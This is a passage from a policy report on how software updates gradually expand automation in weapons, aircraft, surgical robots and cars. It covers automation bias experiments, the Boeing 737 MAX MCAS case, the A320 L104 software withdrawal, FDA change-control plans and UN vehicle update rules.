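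Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. After advice presented as coming from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

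Changing an answer to follow advice is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Among participants who had little confidence in their own ability and knew little about AI, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were corrections, so the advice did roughly as much harm as good. Among the low-confidence participants who knew the most about AI, nearly 70 per cent were corrections, so the advice improved their decisions overall, even though it was often wrong.

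In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

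The difference is large, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right when practising, against 52 per cent for the public. Someone who scores 52 per cent when choosing between two answers is doing little better than guessing, and so has good reason to take advice.

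Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for one still in testing). The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' approach is sensible if the description is up to date, but after an update a drone's reputation may rest on tests of an older release. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied, so an update that removes most errors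 may make operators less likely to catch the rest.

Such experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. These studies don't establish how soldiers behave under fire, when they have more reason to check but less time to do it.

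### Loss of manual skill

Hawley explains in his 2017 account that an operator who only monitors a machine notices faults later and takes longer to resume control. Over time, the operator may also lose basic skills through lack of practice. Hawley says this is a significant problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls, and he expects it among drivers of self-driving cars. He gives no figures for how quickly skill declines. Simulators can provide practice, but it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a person would need to take over.

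The same could happen with target lock. A drone pilot who always uses it gets no practice flying the last few hundred metres by hand, and a new pilot may never learn. If the software then fails to follow a certain kind of vehicle, the pilot has the authority to take over but may lack the skill to hit it. Keeping a manual mode in the software does not solve this unless pilots practise with it.

Training can help, but more automation often requires more of it. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their exercises. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, according to Hawley, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

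### More machines for each person

An armed force can change the operator's job without a software update by giving each operator more machines. Suppose each drone proposes a target every five minutes on average and a check takes 20 seconds, as before. One drone keeps the operator busy for 7 per cent of the time, ten for 67 per cent, and fifteen for all of it.

Problems begin with well under fifteen drones, because proposals do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the chance that another drone sends one during a given check is about 6 per cent with two drones and 45 per cent with ten. The second proposal has to wait, which may leave too little of its 30-second window for the operator to check it. Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut.

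A commander can make this change in a staffing plan, for example because several operators are ill. The software, settings and drones remain as they were when a reviewer examined them, but each target may get much less attention.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that hundreds of coordinated drones may share information and change their behaviour as they fly, which makes them hard for a person to interpret. Giving the operator more time for each decision would not help much if the operator cannot tell why the drones are behaving as they are.

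### Whether a person must always be able to intervene

Bode and Watts argue that control at the moment of use matters more than control during design or planning. They want international law to require that an operator understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choices and abort an attack. It would be hard to meet this standard with many of the fast automatic modes in their catalogue.

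The War on the Rocks article argues the opposite, that a human in the loop sometimes produces worse results than no human, for instance when a ship must defend itself faster than a human can react. It also argues that faith in human control distracts from other ways to make AI safe. Hawley partly agrees. He supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to supervise too closely. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every shot. Hawley says this effectively removed the system from combat, because there is often no time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

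Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, prefer to ask what kinds and levels of control people should have over weapons in general, instead of looking for the line between automation and autonomy. The answer can differ from weapon to weapon. For example, nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or so at a place that someone chose, and few people think that the inability to recall it alone makes artillery unlawful.

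The operator's need to intervene grows when more can change between the last human decision and the impact, and when people leave more of the choice to software. The need is small for a gun that fires at a missile over open sea and large for a munition that circles a road for an hour. An update can increase it by letting the weapon fly longer without a link or attack more kinds of target.

Operators also have to be able to intervene in practice. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had brought the launchers to ready, for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also writes that the American requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having "a warm body at the system's control station". The Patriot let operators abort a missile in flight, so a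 rule that required only an abort function would not have prevented either shootdown.

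## Aircraft software changes and their approval

The US Army's assessors kept evaluating the upgraded Patriot as if it were still a manual system. Civil aviation has stricter rules against this kind of mistake. Before a manufacturer changes an approved airliner or its software, it must work out what the change affects, classify the change and obtain approval. But these rules are meant to keep flight safe, and they do not require anyone to count the tasks that pass from pilot to machine.

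### Minor, major and significant changes

A type certificate records a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety requirements. It covers the software as well as the wings and engines. The two most influential regulators are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects its airworthiness. All other changes are major. The European definition is very similar, and neither definition depends on the amount of new code. A European manufacturer with an approved design organisation can approve its own minor changes, while major ones normally go to EASA. In the US, the FAA can delegate approvals to qualified employees of the manufacturer.

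For a major change, the regulator must also decide which edition of the safety requirements applies. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the US rules. A new design must meet the latest requirements. A changed design can keep older ones if the change is not "significant", if it does not affect a given part, or if the newer requirement would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or construction principles, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. Parts that the change does not affect need no new assessment.

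### DO-178C

The software standard DO-178C determines how thoroughly developers must check a program. Engineers first work out the worst effect a program failure could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the program's level, from A to E, which sets the number of objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
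|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

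Suppose a program should limit how far an aircraft's nose can rise, but only if three conditions are all true. Testing every combination would take 2³ = 8 tests. At level A, developers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. With ten conditions, testing every combination would take 1,024 tests, but level A could take as few as 11.

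These tests show whether the code meets its written requirements, but they cannot show that the requirements are sensible. The levels depend on how serious a failure would be, so they do not measure how much the pilot still decides. Software that takes over a pilot's decision can have a low level if its failure would only be a nuisance. Software that only carries out the pilot's commands may be at level A because the aircraft would crash without it.

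### One change from proposal to installation

In an Airbus A320, elevator aileron computers (ELACs) convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The computers normally prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose lift. After certain failures, they switch to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes software version L104, which adds a nose-up limit in alternate law while the flaps are retracted. The limit delays the stall if the pilot keeps pulling back.

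Airbus's approval file is confidential, but under the rules a change like this would go through roughly the following steps:

1. Engineers describe the new limit and consider how it could fail. If it took effect at the wrong moment, it might stop a pilot from climbing away from a mountain. The worst effect is catastrophic, so the software belongs at level A.
2. They carry out a change impact analysis, which traces everything the new code could affect. FAA guidance lists memory, processing time, the flow of data, inputs and outputs, and the barriers that separate one program from another. The engineers also consider what the pilot will notice.
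3. They classify the change. The aircraft now responds differently to the same pull on the stick, which affects its operational characteristics, so the change is probably major. It is probably not "significant", because the aircraft's configuration and the assumptions behind its approval still hold.
4. They test the new code and repeat the old tests that the analysis identified. At level A, someone other than the developer must check much of this work.
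5. After approval, Airbus gives the software a new part number and sends airlines a bulletin with installation instructions.

The second step largely determines how much work follows. If the engineers overlook a connection between the new limit and an older function, they will not repeat the tests for that function, and the regulator may not be able to tell from the file that anything is missing. The analysis also has to stay up to date. If the engineers later double the strength of the limit, they must return to the first step, because a failure that was only a nuisance before may now be dangerous.

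### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers did not do this consistently for the 737 MAX. In 2011, facing competition from a more efficient A320, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this affected the aircraft's handling. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, engine thrust could push the nose up further. In a steep, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column also slackened as the pilot pulled, although the rules require a smooth response.

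Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Flight tests later showed a similar weakness at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 how much the function had grown.

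| | First design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Where it worked | High-speed turns | Low speeds as well |
| What activated it | A high angle of attack and a high g-force | A high angle of attack |
| Largest single movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Angle-of-attack sensors used at a time | One | One |

The redesign let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far in each activation. The stabiliser could move just under 5 degrees nose-down, so two full activations could take it to the end of its travel if the pilots did not correct the first. The redesign also removed the g-force condition, which had been a second check on whether the aircraft was in an extreme manoeuvre. A single faulty sensor could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had countered it. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the software did not compare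 their readings.

This growth took place entirely during development, before the MAX entered service in May 2017. No airline received an update that enlarged MCAS, so the case is not autonomy creep in the strict sense. It is still relevant because the FAA approved the MAX as a change to the 737, first certified in 1967, rather than as a new type, and did so under the same rules that apply to changes to aircraft in service.

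### What Boeing told regulators and pilots

Boeing had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a small addition. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing described it as an extension of the existing speed trim system, which was technically correct. Boeing had also considered a cockpit light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but dropped the idea.

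Hours after the redesign was approved in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. According to JATR, the FAA group that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled this group about MCAS's extension to low speeds. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

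Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named it to the FAA and foreign regulators and described it as new. JATR found that the FAA did know about MCAS, but that Boeing had spread the information across many documents and separate groups of officials. The documents also omitted key details of how MCAS was designed and the limits of its authority. Boeing had not consistently updated the safety analyses as the design changed, so some officials were examining an earlier, weaker version.

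Some Boeing staff had recognized problems with MCAS. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer questioned the system's reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 others asked whether pilots could counter repeated activations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and that no specific rule required it to. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

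### The crashes and the inquiries

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The next month, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for handling a stabiliser that moves by itself, but neither document mentioned MCAS. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the instructions required, but could not turn the hand wheel to move the stabiliser. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again.

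JATR concluded that the FAA had followed its rule for changed products. It considered the rule effective for individual changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects, how systems interact and how people respond to them. It recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. The committee's staff blamed Boeing's management and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. They noted that Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant, and saw two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the rules themselves needed repair.

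Indonesian investigators also found causes other than software. A repair shop had set the Lion Air sensor incorrectly, and the airline had not properly dealt with faults on earlier flights. The aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight, but that crew turned off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Ethiopia's final report for paying too little attention to what the crew did. These points support better maintenance and training, but they do not excuse the design, because Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would act immediately and its manual did not describe the system they had to recognise.

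The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing kept MCAS automatic but made it safer by restoring limits on its authority and adding a check on its data. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column.

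### The A320 update withdrawn in November 2025

Airliners also gain automation after they enter service. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) advertises software upgrades for existing aircraft, most of which take no more than five hours to install. One keeps the autopilot working after failures that used to disconnect it. Airbus says this makes such disconnections 70 per cent rarer, and that 52 per cent of the A320 family had the upgrade by early 2026. This is autonomy creep, because pilots of these aircraft fly by hand less often after a failure, and it probably makes flying safer. Airbus also says its automatic flight limits have helped to reduce fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90 per cent compared with aircraft that lack electronic flight controls, though newer aircraft differ in other ways too.

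L104, the software with the new nose-up limit, was part of this programme and also kept other automatic limits working after certain double failures. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred as one ELAC took over from another.

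On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, in most cases by returning to the previous software version, L103+. A few days later, fewer than 100 of the approximately 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register might need the change, at three hours of work each.

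The regulators are more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, describes a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case an uncommanded movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. In a separate notice, EASA states that a software update introduced the susceptibility. The order covered only aircraft that had L104 in configurations listed by Airbus, and it allowed later versions without the fault.

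New software can make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation even when the hardware is unchanged. A high-energy particle can turn a 0 in a computer's memory into a 1. Aircraft computers guard against this by having several channels perform the same calculation, and developers can add protection in software. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how the A380's landing-gear software kept three copies of its critical data so that it could detect and repair a damaged one. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of this kind. He presents this as a guess, and the NTSB's investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

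If he is right, the new function may have worked exactly as specified, but the change impact analysis would have missed the function's effect on the computer's resistance to corrupted data. Such an effect is hard to find by testing unless someone deliberately corrupts the data. Nothing published so far shows that the nose-up limit itself caused the incident.

The withdrawal worked quickly because regulators could identify the software by part number and airlines still had the earlier version. But industry sources told Reuters that Airbus lacked a complete, real-time record of which version each aircraft used. In an article about ELACs with loadable software, Airbus warned that this method adds a "not immediately visible" dimension to an aircraft's configuration, so a mechanic who looks only at the box cannot be sure which version is inside.

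Regulators can order software updates as well as withdraw them. The FAA once required airlines to install an earlier ELAC version, L97+, that was better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors. The update reduced a danger similar to the one in MCAS. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, false readings could have activated the aircraft's automatic protections and pushed the nose down continuously.

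### Automatic landing on the MQ-9 and MQ-1C

Each country's armed forces, not its civil regulators, approve military drones through their own system. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation rules, does not cover military aircraft.

For many years, an MQ-9 Reaper needed two crews. A crew near the runway took off and landed by hand over a direct radio link, because the delay on a satellite link makes manual landing dangerous. Another crew, often in the United States, flew the mission in between. The manufacturer, General Atomics, was testing automatic take-off and landing on the MQ-9 by 2012, and the US Air Force later introduced it on aircraft in service. With this function, a distant crew can supervise a take-off or landing by satellite, so the drone can use airfields that have no launch crew.

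The US Army wanted enlisted soldiers without pilot training to operate its MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a smaller drone from the same manufacturer, and made automatic take-off and landing part of the original design. Like the Harpy's search for radars, this function is therefore not autonomy creep, though later improvements to it may be.

Automating landing lets armed forces keep more drones in the air, from more places, with the same number of people, even though landing is not a critical function in an attack. Airworthiness officials have good reason to examine the update closely, because a bad landing can destroy the drone and kill people near the runway.

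### Military airworthiness

| | Civil airliner | US military aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the design | A regulator outside the manufacturer and the airline, with some delegation | An authority within the armed service that uses the aircraft |
| Requirements | Binding published rules | Criteria from a military handbook, adapted to the aircraft |
| Remaining risk | Must meet set limits | Senior officials can accept it if the mission justifies it |
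| Weapons | Not applicable | Whether the aircraft can carry and release them safely |

The military system is more flexible for good reasons. A combat aircraft may have to fly with a known defect because grounding it would be more dangerous for the troops it supports. A drone has no crew on board, so a force may accept a higher risk of losing one over empty desert. The disadvantage is that the same service wants the new function, pays for it and decides whether it is safe enough.

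Some military approvals come close to civil ones. In 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave a type certificate to the Protector, a version of the MQ-9 that General Atomics designed to meet a NATO airworthiness standard. British commanders wanted to fly it in ordinary airspace and over towns, which requires much more evidence that it is reliable than flying in a war zone does.

Even a demanding airworthiness review could miss a large change in targeting if the mission software is separate from the flight software, as it is in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Suppose an update lets an armed MQ-9 mark vehicles on the operator's screen and suggest which to attack. An airworthiness official would need to confirm little more than that the new program cannot affect the flight controls. The official's job does not include judging whether the marked vehicles are lawful targets, and the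 legal review of the aircraft's weapons is a separate process. An update to automatic landing would therefore probably get a closer airworthiness examination than one that changes how the crew chooses targets.

### Machine learning and drones beyond sight

DO-178C suits machine learning poorly. It requires developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they cannot do for the individual numbers in a trained model. Testing every line of code is also uninformative, because a model uses the same few lines to process every image, and whether it recognises a runway in fog depends on its training.

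The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use, and proposes to begin with the learned ones. EASA published its first detailed proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. In the proposal, level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems work with a person who supervises them. EASA's longer-term plan also includes a level 3, for more autonomous systems.

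An update that moved a function from EASA's level 1 to level 2 would have to meet additional requirements, even if the worst effect of a failure stayed the same. EASA's levels could therefore show a change in the pilot's role that would occur without affecting the DO-178C level. They would still not show several small changes within one level. A retrained model also counts as a new version that needs its own assessment, whereas medical regulators can accept a pre-authorised change plan.

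Small civil drones face lighter approval rules. In the United States, operators have needed individual FAA permission to fly them beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. Software would steer the drone while a person monitored the flight and gave simple commands such as "return" or "land", so a conventional remotely piloted drone would need more autonomy to qualify.

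In Europe, an operator who wants to fly a drone beyond sight usually submits a risk assessment and receives an authorisation for a particular kind of operation. The operator must apply again if the operation or its safety measures change significantly. A new lost-link procedure could count as a significant change, because it affects where the drone may come down. An update that lets the drone recognise and follow people probably would not, if the routes and safety measures stayed the same.

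## Updates to surgical robots and road vehicles

A surgeon using the da Vinci robot moves hand controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient only copy those movements. Other surgical robots now perform parts of an operation automatically, and carmakers have added automated driving functions to cars already on the road. Medical regulators and European vehicle authorities examine important changes before installation, while American road-safety officials mostly act after crashes.

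### Autonomy in 49 surgical robots

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and rated each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
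| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3 | Also draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with greater or full autonomy | 0 |

Fifteen of the 49 robots were first cleared before 2015 and later cleared again for expanded capabilities, though these may have been new kinds of operation rather than added autonomy. CorPath, a robot that steers wires through blood vessels, is a clearer case of autonomy creep. When the FDA first cleared it in 2012, the doctor controlled every movement by joystick. In 2018 the FDA cleared software that rotates the wire automatically whenever the doctor pulls it back. Lee and colleagues rate the current model level 2 because of its automated movements.

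Researchers disagree about how to assign levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip replacements while the surgeon watches, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* (August 2026) agrees that most robotic surgery is still at level 1 but rates supervised bone milling of this kind at level 4. If regulators required extra evidence at level 4 and above, the TSolution One would need it on the *Surgery 4.0* scale but not on Lee and colleagues' scale.

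The FDA's public summaries can also be incomplete. Two of the 49 makers reported machine learning in their submissions. Three others advertised it on their websites, but the FDA's summaries of their robots did not mention it. These three may have exaggerated in their marketing or added the function later.

### When a software change needs a new US clearance

Of the 49 robots, 44 reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

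FDA guidance from 2017 applies this rule to software. A change normally needs a new clearance if it does any of the following:

- creates or worsens a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control;
- adds or alters a safeguard against serious harm;
- significantly affects how the device performs its medical task.

A change that only improves cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, does not need a submission to the FDA. The maker applies these tests itself. If it decides against a submission, it keeps a written justification, which FDA officials may see only if they inspect the company.

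The guidance protects against gradual change by requiring makers to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, not with the previous release. Suppose a robot is cleared to move its camera by itself for up to 5 seconds, and each of six updates adds another 5. The sixth update adds only 5 seconds to the previous release, but the maker has to assess the whole increase from 5 seconds to 35.

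However, any cleared device can then serve as the predicate with which the next one is compared. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of equivalent devices ends with one very different from the first. They found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots. These included six of the seven more autonomous robots, at levels 2 and 3, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

### Planning changes in advance

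Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device together with the device itself. The maker can then install the planned updates without a new submission for each. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) describes the three parts that a plan for AI software should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps them.

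Suppose a surgical robot has a camera that follows the surgeon's instruments, and the maker expects to retrain the recognition model as new instruments come on the market. Its plan might contain the following:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the model to recognise up to ten more instruments. The camera will gain no other function.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker will test each new model on recordings from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The model passes if it keeps the active instrument in view at least 98 per cent of the time. The protocol also covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, install it and inform users.
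3. **Impact assessment.** The camera might follow the wrong instrument while another one touches an artery outside the picture. To reduce this risk, the surgeon can take over the camera with a pedal.

The plan would then apply to later changes as follows.

| Later change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A new model recognises three more instruments and scores 99 per cent | The maker installs it and documents the change |
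| A new model scores 96 per cent | The maker cannot install it under the plan |
| The camera also starts zooming in on bleeding | The plan does not cover this, so the ordinary rules apply and probably require a new clearance |

A plan can cover a model that retrains itself automatically. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The FDA also recommends telling users that updates may change how the device performs. The law limits predicate creep by requiring anyone who uses a device with such a plan as a predicate to compare the new product with the version cleared before any planned changes. An updated version can become a predicate only after it has received its own clearance.

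The maker has to disclose early how it wants the device to change. If it hopes the camera will eventually choose what to show, it must either put that in the plan, where the FDA can object, or apply again later. The disadvantage is that the FDA approves the test before anyone knows the results, and the maker then runs the test and judges whether the model has passed. The test may also measure the wrong thing. A model that scores 99 per cent would meet the 98 per cent pass mark even if it led surgeons to stop checking what lies outside the picture.

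### Remote driving in Germany

A car's remote driver sits in a control centre and watches live images from the car's cameras, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany*. Until recently, companies needed individual exemption permits to operate such cars in Germany, according to Vay (2025), a Berlin company that develops the technology. The government set out general rules in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025. The rules allow Vay to deliver rental cars remotely to customers' doors, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

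Germany's rules on remote driving create a uniform national approval procedure but expire after five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The expiry date is useful because officials will have to reconsider remote driving by late 2030, even if no single software update before then seems important enough to prompt a review.

Vay has described remote driving as a first step and plans to add autonomous functions gradually. Fernride, a Munich company, has taken a similar approach with trucks in ports and freight yards. Remote and autonomous driving can share a control centre, because a remote driver can help an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck. heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* mentions this kind of support as one reason remote driving is important.

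A separate German law of 2021 covers vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. It requires a permit for each vehicle and a technical supervisor who can switch off the self-driving function. A company that lets software take over the driving must therefore move from one set of rules to the other, which gives officials a clear occasion to examine the change.

The steps in between are less clear. If one update let the car hold its lane and the next let it choose its speed, but the remote driver remained responsible, the car would probably still count as remotely driven, even though the driver's work would be closer to supervision. Officials would then have to detect the change through the ordinary rules for vehicle software.

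### UN Regulation 156

Kai Frederik Zastrow of the carmaker Stellantis said in a presentation that manufacturers intended to use updates to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already registered (Zastrow 2021). *UN Regulation No. 156* governs such updates in the European Union, Britain, Japan and other countries. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the EU has required compliance since 2022 for vehicle types whose maker changes approved features after registration, and since July 2024 for all new vehicle types.

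The regulation mainly checks how a manufacturer manages updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles in Britain, describes it as an audit in which officials examine the management system and interview people who work with it. A certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect and the configuration before and after.

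The manufacturer must also assess whether the update will "add, alter or enable" functions that were not present or not enabled when the vehicle was approved. The word "enable" covers a function that the manufacturer installed earlier but kept locked, a case that the UN characterisation of autonomous weapons leaves uncertain. The manufacturer has to compare the updated car with the car that officials approved, so it cannot overlook a series of small updates just because each one changes little. The definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, but it refers to an update package, so it probably does not cover a value that a driver changes in a menu.

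Approved software has an identification number called an RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of a UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of RXSWIN format* gives the example of RX79SWIN, for software covered by Regulation 79 on steering. If an update changed how a car steers itself in bends, the process would be roughly this:

1. The manufacturer checks whether the existing test results still cover the steering.
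2. If they do not, it asks the approval authority to extend the approval, and the authority can demand new tests.
3. After the extension, the manufacturer gives the software a new RX79SWIN and lists the exact program versions behind that number in a register.
4. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look it up.

Such a register would have helped during the withdrawal of the A320 update. But the number changes only if an update leads to a new or extended approval, and the manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether it does. The number also identifies software by the regulation it must satisfy, so if a function has no approval requirements, an update to it can change the driver's job without changing the number.

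Officials are trying to extend the system. The UN's vehicle forum has adopted a revised Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. A May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on steering, automated lane keeping and driver assistance.

### Tesla's updates and the 2023 recall

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, without advance government approval of each model, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects. Teslas are not teleoperated, since the driver sits in the car, but they are a good comparison because updates have changed the driver's job in much the same way as a drone operator's.

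From October 2014, Tesla built cars with cameras and other sensors that the first software hardly used. A year later, an update switched on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Later updates let the car change lanes on motorways and stop at traffic lights automatically. By November 2022, any North American owner who had paid for the "Full Self-Driving" option could let the car drive through city streets, although the driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

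Updates have also removed functions. One Tesla driving mode let the car roll slowly through some stop signs. After NHTSA objected, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in February 2022 and switched the function off with an update.

NHTSA opened a larger investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer, had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The software could therefore follow a lane as designed and still be defective, because the design did too little to keep the driver attentive. The US Army's assessors overlooked a similar problem with the Patriot.

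Tesla's remedy was another update, with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened an inquiry into the remedy, because updated cars had been in 20 more crashes. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

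### The Tesla investigations by late 2026
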